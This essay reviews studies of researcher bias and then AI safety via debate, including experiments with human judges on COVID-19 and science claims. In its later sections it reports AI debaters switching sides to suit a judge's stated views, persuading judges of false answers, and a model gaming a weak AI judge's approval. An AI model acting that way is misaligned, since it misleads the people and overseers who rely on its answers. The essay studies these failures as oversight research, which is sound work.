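### Allegiance to a therapy

Scientists also produce the evidence that reviewers judge, and most of them have some stake in it. Psychotherapy researchers have studied this for decades by comparing trial results with the investigators' allegiance, meaning their belief in one of the therapies tested. In 1999 Lester Luborsky and colleagues examined 29 comparisons between therapies and reported a correlation of 0.85 between allegiance and which therapy did better. A 2013 overview of 30 meta-analyses by Thomas Munder and colleagues put the average correlation at about 0.26, which corresponds to only 7% of the variation in outcomes.

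Even the smaller correlation could mislead a patient if most of the enthusiastic researchers favor one therapy. But the correlation doesn't show that allegiance distorts results. A researcher may believe in a therapy because it did well in her earlier trials, and then the therapy's success explains both her loyalty and her new result. Her team may also deliver it more skillfully than the rival treatment, which would make the comparison unfair even if no one misjudged the data. And raters often infer allegiance from the published article, but the researcher may have written its introduction after she knew the trial's result.

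### Many teams with the same data

Giving researchers the same data can rule out some of these explanations. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 161 researchers in 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Their answers ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objected that the teams had not all tested the same hypothesis, because they could choose among measures of immigration and among six outcomes, from health care to pensions. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered that they had copied a common situation in which social scientists have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

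Researchers' findings can vary widely even without political motives. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes 70 teams that tested nine hypotheses on the same set of brain scans. No two teams prepared the data the same way, and their choices affected their conclusions.

Before the immigration analysis began, the organizers asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Their original report concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the variation. Borjas and Breznau reanalyzed 1,253 estimates from 71 of the teams and disagreed. The original model had held the teams' technical choices constant, which can hide the influence of their views. If a team opposed to immigration picks a method because it gives a negative answer, the model compares that team only with others that used the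 same method.

| | Anti-immigration teams | Pro-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated effect on support | −0.019 | 0.014 |
| Estimates that were significantly negative | 11.9% | 2.8% |
| Estimates that were significantly positive | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The gap between the averages is only 0.033. It grew to 0.085 (standard error 0.031) once Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines and other characteristics, a difference comparable to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all estimates. Five technical decisions accounted for about two thirds of the gap. Adjusting for the researchers' prior belief in the hypothesis didn't change the result, so expectation alone doesn't easily explain the gap. Other participants scored the methods without knowing which teams had used them, and gave lower scores to teams with strong views on either side than to moderate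 teams. Borjas and Breznau acknowledged in City Journal that the average skew was small and that the extremes stood out.

Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl have challenged Borjas and Breznau's finding, according to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. The association appears only after adjusting for discipline, and Borjas and Breznau did not explain why discipline would mask it. The adjustment also left four teams each alone in a category, so they dropped out of the estimate because there were no other teams to compare them with. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions of the analysis, and the association was significant only in the original and two similar versions.

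Those 81 null results are not independent tests, and a comparison of 71 teams, few of them opposed to immigration, could easily miss a modest effect. But a finding that depends on how the analyst classifies four teams is poor evidence of bias. It is also unclear which answer each side would have wanted. As a reader of the post pointed out, some libertarians favor immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for welfare. The project does establish that competent researchers can get very different answers from the same data, which leaves plenty of room for their preferences to influence the answer.

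### Hiding the result or fixing the test in advance

Mahoney suggested asking reviewers to judge a study's relevance and methods without seeing its results. This results-blind review makes it impossible to mark a method down for its result, whereas an instruction to consider the opposite relies on the reviewer to follow it. In his own study, reviewers who saw no results recommended the manuscript at least as strongly as those who saw a welcome result, and much more strongly than those who saw an unwelcome one, which is early evidence that results-blind review changes decisions. However, one of these reviewers thought that only one of the possible results would merit publication, and several complained about having to judge half an article. They also disagreed widely with each other, but Mahoney warned that training reviewers to agree might only give them all the same prejudice.

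Registered reports apply the same idea before the study takes place. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis, and if the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing whatever they find, provided they follow it. This limits the researchers as well as the reviewers, because the researchers can't try several analyses and report the one they like. They can still choose a method that they expect to favor their side.

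In 2021 Anne Scheel and two colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. Psychologists' hypotheses are unlikely to be right 96% of the time. But researchers chose which format to use, and many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies whose findings were already in doubt. Some of the gap may therefore come from riskier hypotheses in the registered reports rather than less bias.

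In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and settle beforehand which results would count for each side. Richard Wiseman, a skeptic about psychic powers, and Marilyn Schlitz, who believed in them, did this in the 1990s to test whether people can sense somebody staring at them over a video link. Each ran separate sessions in the same laboratory, using the same procedure. Schlitz's participants showed a significant effect and Wiseman's did not. A second joint study produced the same pattern, but a later one found no effect for either researcher.

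Neither collaborator could dismiss the other's results by blaming the design, an advantage over running two rival studies. They still had to work out whether the early difference was due to chance or to how each had treated the participants. Most evidence for adversarial collaboration comes from individual projects like this one, with no matching projects run by one side alone for comparison, so it is hard to say how much bias the method removes.

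## What these findings predict for lay judges of AI debates

Wiseman and Schlitz could check each other's work because both knew the subject. Some AI researchers want to use the same kind of rivalry to help people who lack such knowledge. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, often a non-expert, decides between them. If the question is a contested claim, the judge is in much the same position as a student reading two studies of the death penalty.

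### Debate and consultancy

Developers train AI systems partly by having people grade their answers, then training the systems to give more answers of the kind people liked. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, point out that this works only while people can recognize a good answer. Someone who can't do a backflip can still tell whether a robot has done one. But if a system knows far more than its judge, she may miss a subtle flaw in its answer, and her approval then rewards answers that only look right.

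They propose having a second system point out the flaws. Since the second system may be wrong too, the first can reply. The simplest version goes like this:

1. Both systems receive a question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
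5. One system's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as possible.

After training, a system can simply answer questions without a debate.

Irving and colleagues hope that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In their arithmetic example, one system states how many prime numbers there are below a million and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If its total is wrong, its figure for at least one half must be wrong too. The opponent names that half, the first system has to split it again, and after about 20 splits they disagree about a single number. The judge, who could not have counted the primes herself, only has to check whether that number is prime. Disputes about vaccines or gun laws can rarely be split this neatly into smaller claims.

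Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran it in three rounds. The judge first said whether she thought a claim was true and how confident she was. An AI adviser, assigned the correct side half the time, then made its case and answered her questions before she gave a final verdict. In their debates, two AI systems argued opposite sides and the judge could question either.

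Consultancy resembles ordinary training on human approval, where nobody argues the other side, so comparing it with debate shows what an opponent adds. Suppose a skilled adviser can make a case for either answer that seems to deserve a likelihood ratio of 6. An undecided judge who takes the case at face value will be 86% sure of whatever the adviser argued, and she will be right half the time. If she realizes that the adviser could have argued the opposite equally well, she should ignore the case, and she learns nothing. An opponent might reduce the apparent strength of the false case to 2 while the true case stays at 6. She would then be 75% sure of the true answer.

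Researchers have changed the original debate game in ways that could matter for biased judges. They usually assign one system the wrong answer, whereas Irving and colleagues wanted both systems to be free to tell the truth. Michael and colleagues also dropped the rule that a debater caught in a lie automatically loses. Without that rule, a judge can no longer decide the debate by recognizing one lie and has to weigh the whole exchange, which gives her prior beliefs more room to affect the verdict.

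### A judge who starts out wrong

Whether debate works depends on the people judging it as well as on the AI. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) argues that debate may amplify a judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. A biased judge could reach better verdicts than she would alone if she is willing to adjust when someone reveals her bias. If she won't listen to criticism of evidence that supports her view, she could reach worse ones, because the debaters would learn to give her more of that evidence.

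Suppose a claim is true, but a judge holds odds of 4 to 1 against it, a probability of 20%. The honest debater's case deserves a likelihood ratio of 6 in favor of the claim, and the dishonest debater's case deserves a ratio of 2 against it. If she weighs both fairly, her odds become

1/4 × 6 ÷ 2 = 3/4

which is a probability of 43%. She has made no mistake in weighing the arguments, but her verdict is still wrong.

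Now suppose she gives the unwelcome case half its proper weight. Because likelihood ratios multiply, half the weight means the square root of the ratio, and the square root of 6 is about 2.45. Her odds become

1/4 × 2.45 ÷ 2 = 0.31

or 23%. The table adds a second judge, who starts at odds of 4 to 1 in favor of the claim and may discount the dishonest case in the same way.

| Judge | Before the debate | After, if fair | After, if she gives the unwelcome case half weight |
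|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the true claim | 20% | 43% | 23% |
| Believes the true claim | 80% | 92% | 94% |
| Gap | 60 points | 49 points | 71 points |

Both judges move toward the truth in every case, but one of them gives the wrong verdict both before and after the debate. A researcher who counted only correct verdicts would conclude that the debate had achieved nothing. Asking judges for probabilities would show the movement. It could also help a panel with equal numbers from each side, whose votes would be tied here. The two judges' probabilities for the true answer average 68% if they are fair and 59% if they are biased, so a panel that used the average would reach the correct verdict either way.

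Bias makes the doubting judge much harder to persuade. Against the same dishonest case, the honest case would need a ratio above 8 to bring her past even odds if she is fair, and above 64 if she is biased. If she instead heard several debates like this one, each about independent evidence, she would reach the right verdict after two debates if fair and after seven if biased.

Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps judges above some level of ability and misleads those below it, though they call this only an intuition. In the example, no single level of ability would be enough for every question, because even a perfectly fair judge fails if she starts far enough from the truth.

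Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges. This helps if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. Three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time reach the right majority verdict 65% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. On a question where most people start with the wrong belief, a random panel could therefore do worse than one judge.

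### Predictions that experiments can test

The psychological findings suggest fairly specific predictions about lay judges:

| Earlier finding | Prediction for AI debates | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People rate congenial evidence more highly | Judges will rate the debater on their own side as stronger | Opposing camps rate the same debaters alike |
| Opposing groups usually move in the direction of the evidence | Both camps will move toward the side with the better case | The camps move in opposite directions |
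| People with different priors can weigh evidence equally and still disagree | A gap between the camps will remain after one debate | One debate brings the camps together |
| Numerate people read data more accurately but are just as partisan | Numerate judges will be right more often but favor their own side as much as others do | The partisan gap changes with numeracy |
| Percentages helped people read unwelcome data | Judges will be fairer if debaters show percentages as well as raw counts | Clearer data leave the partisan gap unchanged |
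| People follow their party's position, and hostility makes them less receptive | Judges will do worse if arguments mention party positions or insult one side | Such cues make no difference |

The first prediction has the most evidence behind it, and debates are a good way to test it because judges from both camps can read the same transcript. Including neutral judges and describing the evidence in full would help to separate bias from reasonable reliance on prior beliefs.

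To test the second prediction, researchers should measure judges' beliefs before and after the debate instead of asking them how much their beliefs changed. The prediction also depends on one case being clearly better. If the honest case deserved a ratio of only 3, the biased judges in the example would move apart, from 20% to 18% and from 80% to 89%. Polarization is therefore most likely in close debates, and a study that used only one-sided debates could miss it.

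The predictions about numeracy and percentages are less certain, because the evidence for them comes mainly from small tables of numbers, not long arguments.

Researchers could test identity cues by adding a political party's position to one of two otherwise identical transcripts. The cue could make judges less accurate even if they sensibly treat it as information, because the party may be wrong. On medical questions, researchers should also record judges' own choices, such as whether they have refused a vaccine.

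Human judges became more accurate after debate but not after consultancy, both in Rahman and colleagues' experiment and in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). However, overall accuracy tests few of these predictions directly.

### Debaters that adapt to the judge

The studies people read in psychology experiments don't change to suit the reader, but AI debaters can adapt to their judge, and training rewards them for winning. A debater that could choose its side in front of the doubting judge would have a better chance of winning with the false answer, since even a fair judge with her prior would end up thinking it more likely. If both debaters chose this way, they would give the same false answer and she would never hear the case for the true one.

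Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether AI models choose sides to suit the judge. They asked four models 300 moral and other subjective questions, repeating and rewording each one, and kept the 145 on which all four gave consistent answers. They then described to each model a judge whose outlook conflicted with its answer, and let it choose which side to defend. For example, a model that put duty ahead of retribution might face a judge who favored vigilante justice.

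The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favor. They switched much less when they had no description of the judge. Expecting an opponent had no consistent effect, since two of the models switched more often for debates and the other two for consultancy.

This doesn't show that flattering the judge worked, because the actual judge was a fifth model that the researchers told to be objective and didn't ask to play the role they had described. The questions also had no agreed answers, so the study can't show whether debate led to correct verdicts.

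Speaking order also affected who won. When the debaters took turns, the second could answer the first in every round and had the last word. The second debater won significantly more often than chance in five of the six model pairings. In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues therefore had both debaters write at the same time. They also did not tell the debaters what the judges already believed, which makes it harder to tailor an argument to an individual judge, though a debater might still guess what most people believe.

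One of the 2025 results seems more encouraging. Models won more often when they defended the answer they had originally given, which Carro and colleagues take as evidence that lying convincingly is hard. But the models may have won simply because the judge already agreed with their original answers. It chose the same answer to a given question in about 85% of debates, whichever models were arguing.

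Debaters can also gain from slanted rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), it moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side using it, whether or not that side was right.

### How an opponent could counteract bias

When a debater appeals to a judge's beliefs, its opponent can expose the appeal. Irving and Askell explicitly allow debaters to point out biases that might mislead the judge. In a consultancy, only the judge can do this, and she may not know that she needs to. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many errors in consultancies with human advisers arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

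An opposing debater can also check the studies that a biased reader doesn't. The woman in the earlier example became sixteen times too confident by checking only the ten unwelcome studies. A debater arguing against her view would have good reason to check the ten welcome ones. If it found the four flawed studies among them and she accepted its criticisms, her odds would return to where they started.

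A debater could also ask a judge to consider the opposite, as the experimenters did in 1984. If that persuaded the doubting judge to give the honest case full weight, her confidence in the honest answer would rise from 23% to 43%. If the honest debater also exposed the dishonest case's weak points and so lowered its ratio from 2 to 1.2, her confidence would rise to 56% and she would reach the right verdict.

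Irving and colleagues think honesty has another advantage if a debater need only refute one of its opponent's arguments to win, because a dishonest debater then can't overwhelm the judge with weak points. They concede that the judge may find this rule unnatural, and that a debater's emotionally convincing point may still influence her after the opponent has shown another of that debater's points to be misleading.

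Irving and colleagues tested debate with an AI judge, a simple image classifier trained to recognize handwritten digits from six pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest debater had to commit to a false digit in advance, and 74.4% if it could leave its answer open. This suggests that judges should make each debater state its claim precisely at the start.

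*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debate procedures and proves that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with vastly more. But as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out, such proofs treat the human's judgments as correct by definition, so they don't cover a judge who misjudges unwelcome arguments.

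In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge's approval as the reward. Without an opponent, the model increasingly won approval for wrong answers. When a critic argued against the model, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Adding a critic was not enough by itself, because the researchers also had to limit the critic to keep it from exploiting the judge. The judge also had no political loyalties that either side could appeal to.

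Much depends on how human judges treat rebuttals, because a rebuttal that attacks a judge's own side is itself an unwelcome argument. A judge who gives all unwelcome arguments half weight will also give half weight to a rebuttal that exposes a falsehood she wants to believe. Irving and colleagues expect skilled debaters to try to influence this bias, and they think the effect will be good only if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify. The honest debater's best chance may be to lead the argument to a fact the judge can check herself, since she then doesn't have to trust a debater she disagrees with.

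## Experiments on AI debate with judges who hold prior beliefs

Judges in the early debate experiments answered questions about a text they couldn't see, so they had few opinions of their own to defend. The best-known example comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues. The AI debaters could read the text, and human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when they heard from a more persuasive consultant, a single AI arguing for one answer.

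People who judge a dispute about vaccines usually already have an opinion, and no hidden text contains the answer. Two groups of researchers have since recorded human judges' beliefs and then run debates for them.

### Two camps judge claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people and selected 68. Half held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19, in line with the scientific consensus, and half were skeptical. They judged claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as that homemade cloth masks block airborne particles less well than surgical ones. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, and they had relevant sources to cite. Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after each session. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and these are the percentages of correct answers:

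| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Skeptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Mainstream and skeptical judges both gained about 7 points from debate. Rahman and colleagues emphasize that mainstream judges did 15.2 points better after debate than after consultancy, but about half of that difference arose because consultancy made them worse. Skeptics did 4.7 points better after debate than after consultancy, a difference that was not statistically significant. More than half of it existed before the judges heard any adviser, because skeptics happened to start 2.7 points higher in the debates.

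It is doubtful that debate helps mainstream judges more than skeptics. Debate's advantage over consultancy differed between the two groups, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.13) in a statistical model that accounted for the same people judging many claims.

The version that Rahman and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025 also had human judges assess claims about climate change. It reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The advantage was 10 points for COVID-19, so it was presumably about 4 for climate change, where Americans are more firmly divided by party than they are over whether cloth masks work.

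Debate also left judges with more realistic confidence than consultancy did. Their final answers averaged 0.231 on the forecaster's penalty after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, where lower is better. Neither score is good. Always claiming to be 50% sure would have scored 0.25, better than the average for judges who had listened to a single adviser. After debate, a judge with average accuracy who always claimed to be 70% sure would have scored about 0.21, which also beats the actual average.

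Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges told to adopt the participants' backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after debate.

### How far a single adviser moved people

The consultancies allow a simple test of stubbornness, because the adviser opposed the judge's first answer about half the time. This table shows how many judges abandoned their first answer:

| What the adviser did | All judges | Mainstream | Skeptical |
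|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed a wrong answer | 75% | 78% | 72% |
| Opposed a right answer | 51% | 61% | 39% |
| Supported a wrong answer | 19% | 9% | 28% |
| Supported a right answer | 10% | 9% | 12% |

Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently provoked resistance, but 60% of the judges whose adviser disagreed with them switched to the adviser's answer. Mainstream judges gave up a correct answer 61% of the time when a wrong adviser argued against it. These judges seem much too easily persuaded, whereas research on biased assimilation would lead us to expect them to hold on to their prior beliefs too firmly.

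The judges could tell good arguments from bad to some extent, since an opposing adviser won them over more often when it was right. Consultancy still did not improve their accuracy, because most of them had started with the right answer. Wrong advisers misled about half of the 140 correct judges they faced, which was slightly more people than right advisers corrected by winning over about three quarters of 83 mistaken judges.

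Judges agreed with their adviser in 50% of sessions before hearing its case and in 73% afterward, although the adviser was right only 49% of the time. They gave its case far too much weight if they knew that its side had been assigned at random, but their trust is easier to excuse if they didn't, because people generally expect an adviser to believe its own advice.

Skeptics resisted advisers who were wrong better than mainstream judges did, and were almost as willing to accept correction from those who were right. This may be because people who distrust official accounts of COVID-19 also distrust AI advice that sounds confident. That distrust would have helped here, since half the advice was bad. But each group had only 34 people, so a few unusually gullible or suspicious judges could have produced much of the difference.

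Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had already found, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, that private conversations with an AI can change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories. The AI argued against the conspiracy theories, so the study doesn't show whether these people would have resisted an equally fluent case for something false. The consultancies suggest that many people would be persuaded by such a case.

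A longer conversation with a consultant may increase false agreement. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that, in experiments with AI judges on code, logic and mathematics, a full consultancy produced much more false agreement than either a debate or a consultant's opening statement alone. Human judges might behave differently, but if they don't, letting them question a dishonest adviser could do more harm than good.

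The value of a second adviser depends on how trustworthy the first one is. Judges in the COVID-19 experiment reached the correct answer 84% of the time when their adviser was right and 37% of the time when their adviser was wrong. If those rates held however often advisers were right, a single adviser who was right about 70% of the time would match debate, and a more accurate one would beat it. Debate is better suited to cases where nobody knows how far to trust the adviser.

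### What the opponent added

An opponent could help by correcting judges who start out wrong or by protecting those who start out right. In these sessions it only did the second. The figures are calculated from the percentages that Rahman and colleagues report:

| Outcome | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who began wrong and ended right | 45% | 46% |
| Judges who began right and ended wrong | 15% | 31% |

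The consultancy figures average over right and wrong advisers. A judge who began wrong had about an even chance of getting an adviser who told her so, and if she did, she usually changed her mind. In a debate she always heard the case for the right answer, but she also heard a case for the wrong answer she already believed, and the two effects were about equal.

Judges who were very sure of a wrong answer were the hardest to correct. Debate corrected 62% of mistaken judges whose initial confidence was 40 or lower out of 100, but only 33% of those above 70. Consultancy corrected 42% of the more confident group, though the difference from debate could be chance. This result is a concern for anyone hoping to use debate to change the minds of committed people. Like Rita's small shift, though, it is not in itself a sign of bias.

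Rahman and colleagues had two AI models check the debates and consultancies for persuasion strategies listed by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. Both models found that advisers used conflicting evidence as an argument in 67% of debate cases and about half of consultancy cases. The advisers rarely told stories, built rapport or appealed to empathy. In the consultancies, advisers on the wrong side encouraged the judge to think critically slightly more often than those on the right side (20% to 23% of cases against 15%), so this encouragement does not guarantee that an adviser is honest.

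### Unfamiliar questions about science

Carro and colleagues asked 507 participants about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aviation and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules). They balanced the groups so that about half of the participants held a true general belief about their topic and half held a false one. For example, someone who falsely believes that supersonic aircraft never existed is more likely to think that American policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research rather than an existing market.

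Each participant chose between two specific statements, read a finished debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each person saw only one debate, so nothing learned in one session could affect the next. Rahman and colleagues could not avoid this kind of carryover.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028). After consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance.

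The gain from debate is probably smaller than the measured 16 points. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, while participants in the other conditions started close to 50%. A group that has bad luck with its first guesses will tend to do better when it guesses again, even if it has read nothing useful. The experiment had no control group that answered twice without reading anything in between.

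Two other groups provide a check, because they also answered, read a debate and answered again before a group discussion. Their accuracy rose by 11 points in one group and 4 in the other. The average gain across all three groups was about 10 points, close to the 7 points in the COVID-19 experiment, which makes both results more believable.

The direct comparison with consultancy provides weaker evidence. Final accuracy was 9 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but the percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so the margin of error on that difference is roughly 15 points.

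Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. If the debate had corrected their general belief, they should have done better on the new question too. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it (95% confidence interval for the second figure, 49% to 67%), an increase that could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit appeared to transfer, because people did about as well on the new question as others had done on the one debated. The experiment can't settle this, because with so few participants the difference between those two results could be as much as 15 points either way.

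These beliefs were also not tied to political identity. The researchers chose topics that participants would know little about, such as the history of supersonic flight, where changing one's mind carries little social risk. Many participants may have had no opinion until the researchers asked for one. The experiment shows that debate can correct weak and mistaken beliefs, which is useful for supervising AI on technical questions, but it provides almost no evidence about judges whose political party has taken a side.

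### Juries of several judges

Irving and colleagues suggested letting several judges vote. Carro and colleagues tested this by combining individual judges' answers into jury votes. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, the juries' accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028). With equal votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

Most of this improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. The individuals whose answers went into the juries were right about 61% of the time after debate, so weighted voting added around 4 points and ordinary voting 1 or 2. Judging from the percentages, there were 72 juries, too few to establish a difference that small.

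The votes followed the pattern that the math of majority voting predicts. Before the debate, fewer than half of the individuals were right, and the majority vote was less accurate than the average individual. Afterward, more than half were right, and the majority vote was slightly more accurate than the average individual.

Discussing the debate after reading it did not clearly improve people's accuracy. Accuracy was 63.0% before small-group discussion and 62.2% after. When people discussed the debate with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but this change could be due to chance. Confidence was more useful for identifying correct answers. Answers from people who rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100 after the debate were right 75% of the time, but made up only 28% of the total.

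Debate did not consistently help AI judges. When the researchers gave them no particular beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Claude Sonnet 4 also showed something like attitude polarization when the researchers told it what to believe. Its accuracy after debate rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with true general beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with false beliefs rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. A model instructed to hold a view may be playing a role, so neither result is a good guide to how people with real convictions would react.

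Differences among the members mattered most in panels of AI judges. One experiment compared panels of seven copies of one model with panels drawn from several models with different invented backgrounds. Discussion raised accuracy in the mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but not in the uniform ones.

Conformity was part of the reason. In the uniform panels, members of the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. In uniform panels of three, requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

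These results support choosing judges with different outlooks and counting their votes separately. However, the mixed panels differed in two ways at once, and Carro and colleagues did not test voting in those panels.

### The predictions so far

The first prediction was that judges would rate the debater on their own side as stronger. Neither experiment asked people to rate the debaters, so this prediction remains untested in that form. In *This House Debates AI*, people rated 100 debates between an AI model and experienced human debaters, and their opinions tended to move toward whichever side they thought had won. Good arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have picked the side they already favored as the winner and then become surer of their view.

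The verdicts in the COVID-19 debates do allow an indirect test. A biased judge should stick to her first answer more than its accuracy warrants. Judges kept their first answer 85% of the time when it was right and 55% of the time when it was wrong. The formulas used for judgments of news turn these figures into a discernment of 0.90 and a threshold of −0.58 for accepting one's own first answer. First answers were right 63% of the time, so the best threshold for a judge with that discernment would be

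ln(0.37 ÷ 0.63) ÷ 0.90 ≈ −0.60

The judges therefore favored their first answers almost exactly as much as they should have. Neither mainstream judges nor skeptics appear to have been stubborn when the same calculation is done for each group. It gives −0.64 for mainstream judges, compared with a best value of −0.62, and −0.52 for skeptics, compared with a best value of −0.57.

This is an average, and very stubborn judges could be canceling out very pliable ones. A judge's first answer to a specific question may also differ from her camp's position. Skeptics and mainstream judges began with nearly the same accuracy, 62% and 64%, which suggests that many of the claims did not divide them. A skeptic can readily agree, for example, that cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. A claim central to the dispute, such as whether vaccines prevented deaths, would be a harder test.

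The results give only modest support to the prediction that both camps would move toward the better case, because the camps started in nearly the same place and had little reason to move differently. Both became more accurate by the same amount. When the researchers combined answers with confidence, skeptics moved an average of 14.6 points toward the truth and mainstream judges moved 15.3. This looks like the parallel updating that Coppock describes, and nothing in the results suggests that debate pushes people's views further apart.

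The third prediction was that a gap between the camps would remain after one debate. It can't be judged right or wrong because the gap in accuracy was small to begin with, at 2.2 points before the debate and 2.1 after. The results for individuals support the idea more. More than half of those who began with a wrong answer still gave it after the debate, and the confident ones were the least likely to change their answer.

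The other predictions are untested. Rahman and colleagues asked how familiar participants were with AI and Carro and colleagues recorded confidence, but neither reports a test of numeracy, so nobody knows whether numerate judges are more accurate, more partisan or both. Nobody has varied whether debaters present raw counts or percentages. The researchers also did not add party positions or insults to otherwise identical debates, and such cues were probably rare because the advisers' style was mostly factual. Kim found that hostility was what made partisans respond unevenly to evidence, so these experiments may have tested debate under the conditions in which people are most reasonable.

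Both experiments also used questions with agreed answers, because researchers can't measure accuracy without them. Rahman and colleagues screened their claims to make sure reliable sources could verify them. In an unresolved dispute over a new drug or a gun law, the best sources may conflict, and an honest debater would have less evidence to cite. Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements and did not have experts check them, so a few of the supposedly correct answers could be wrong.

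The COVID-19 experiment had 896 sessions but only 68 judges, who averaged 8.8 debates or 6.6 consultancies each. If some judges are generally easier to persuade than others, sessions with the same judge will tend to have similar results, and the 896 sessions will provide less information than they would with a different judge each time.

The human judges faced AI advisers from 2024 and 2025, and later models may argue better. If the pattern Khan and colleagues found holds for contested claims, more skillful advisers would make debate more helpful and consultancy more dangerous. But their judges had no stake in the answers, and a more skillful debater might also be better at working out what a committed judge wants to hear.
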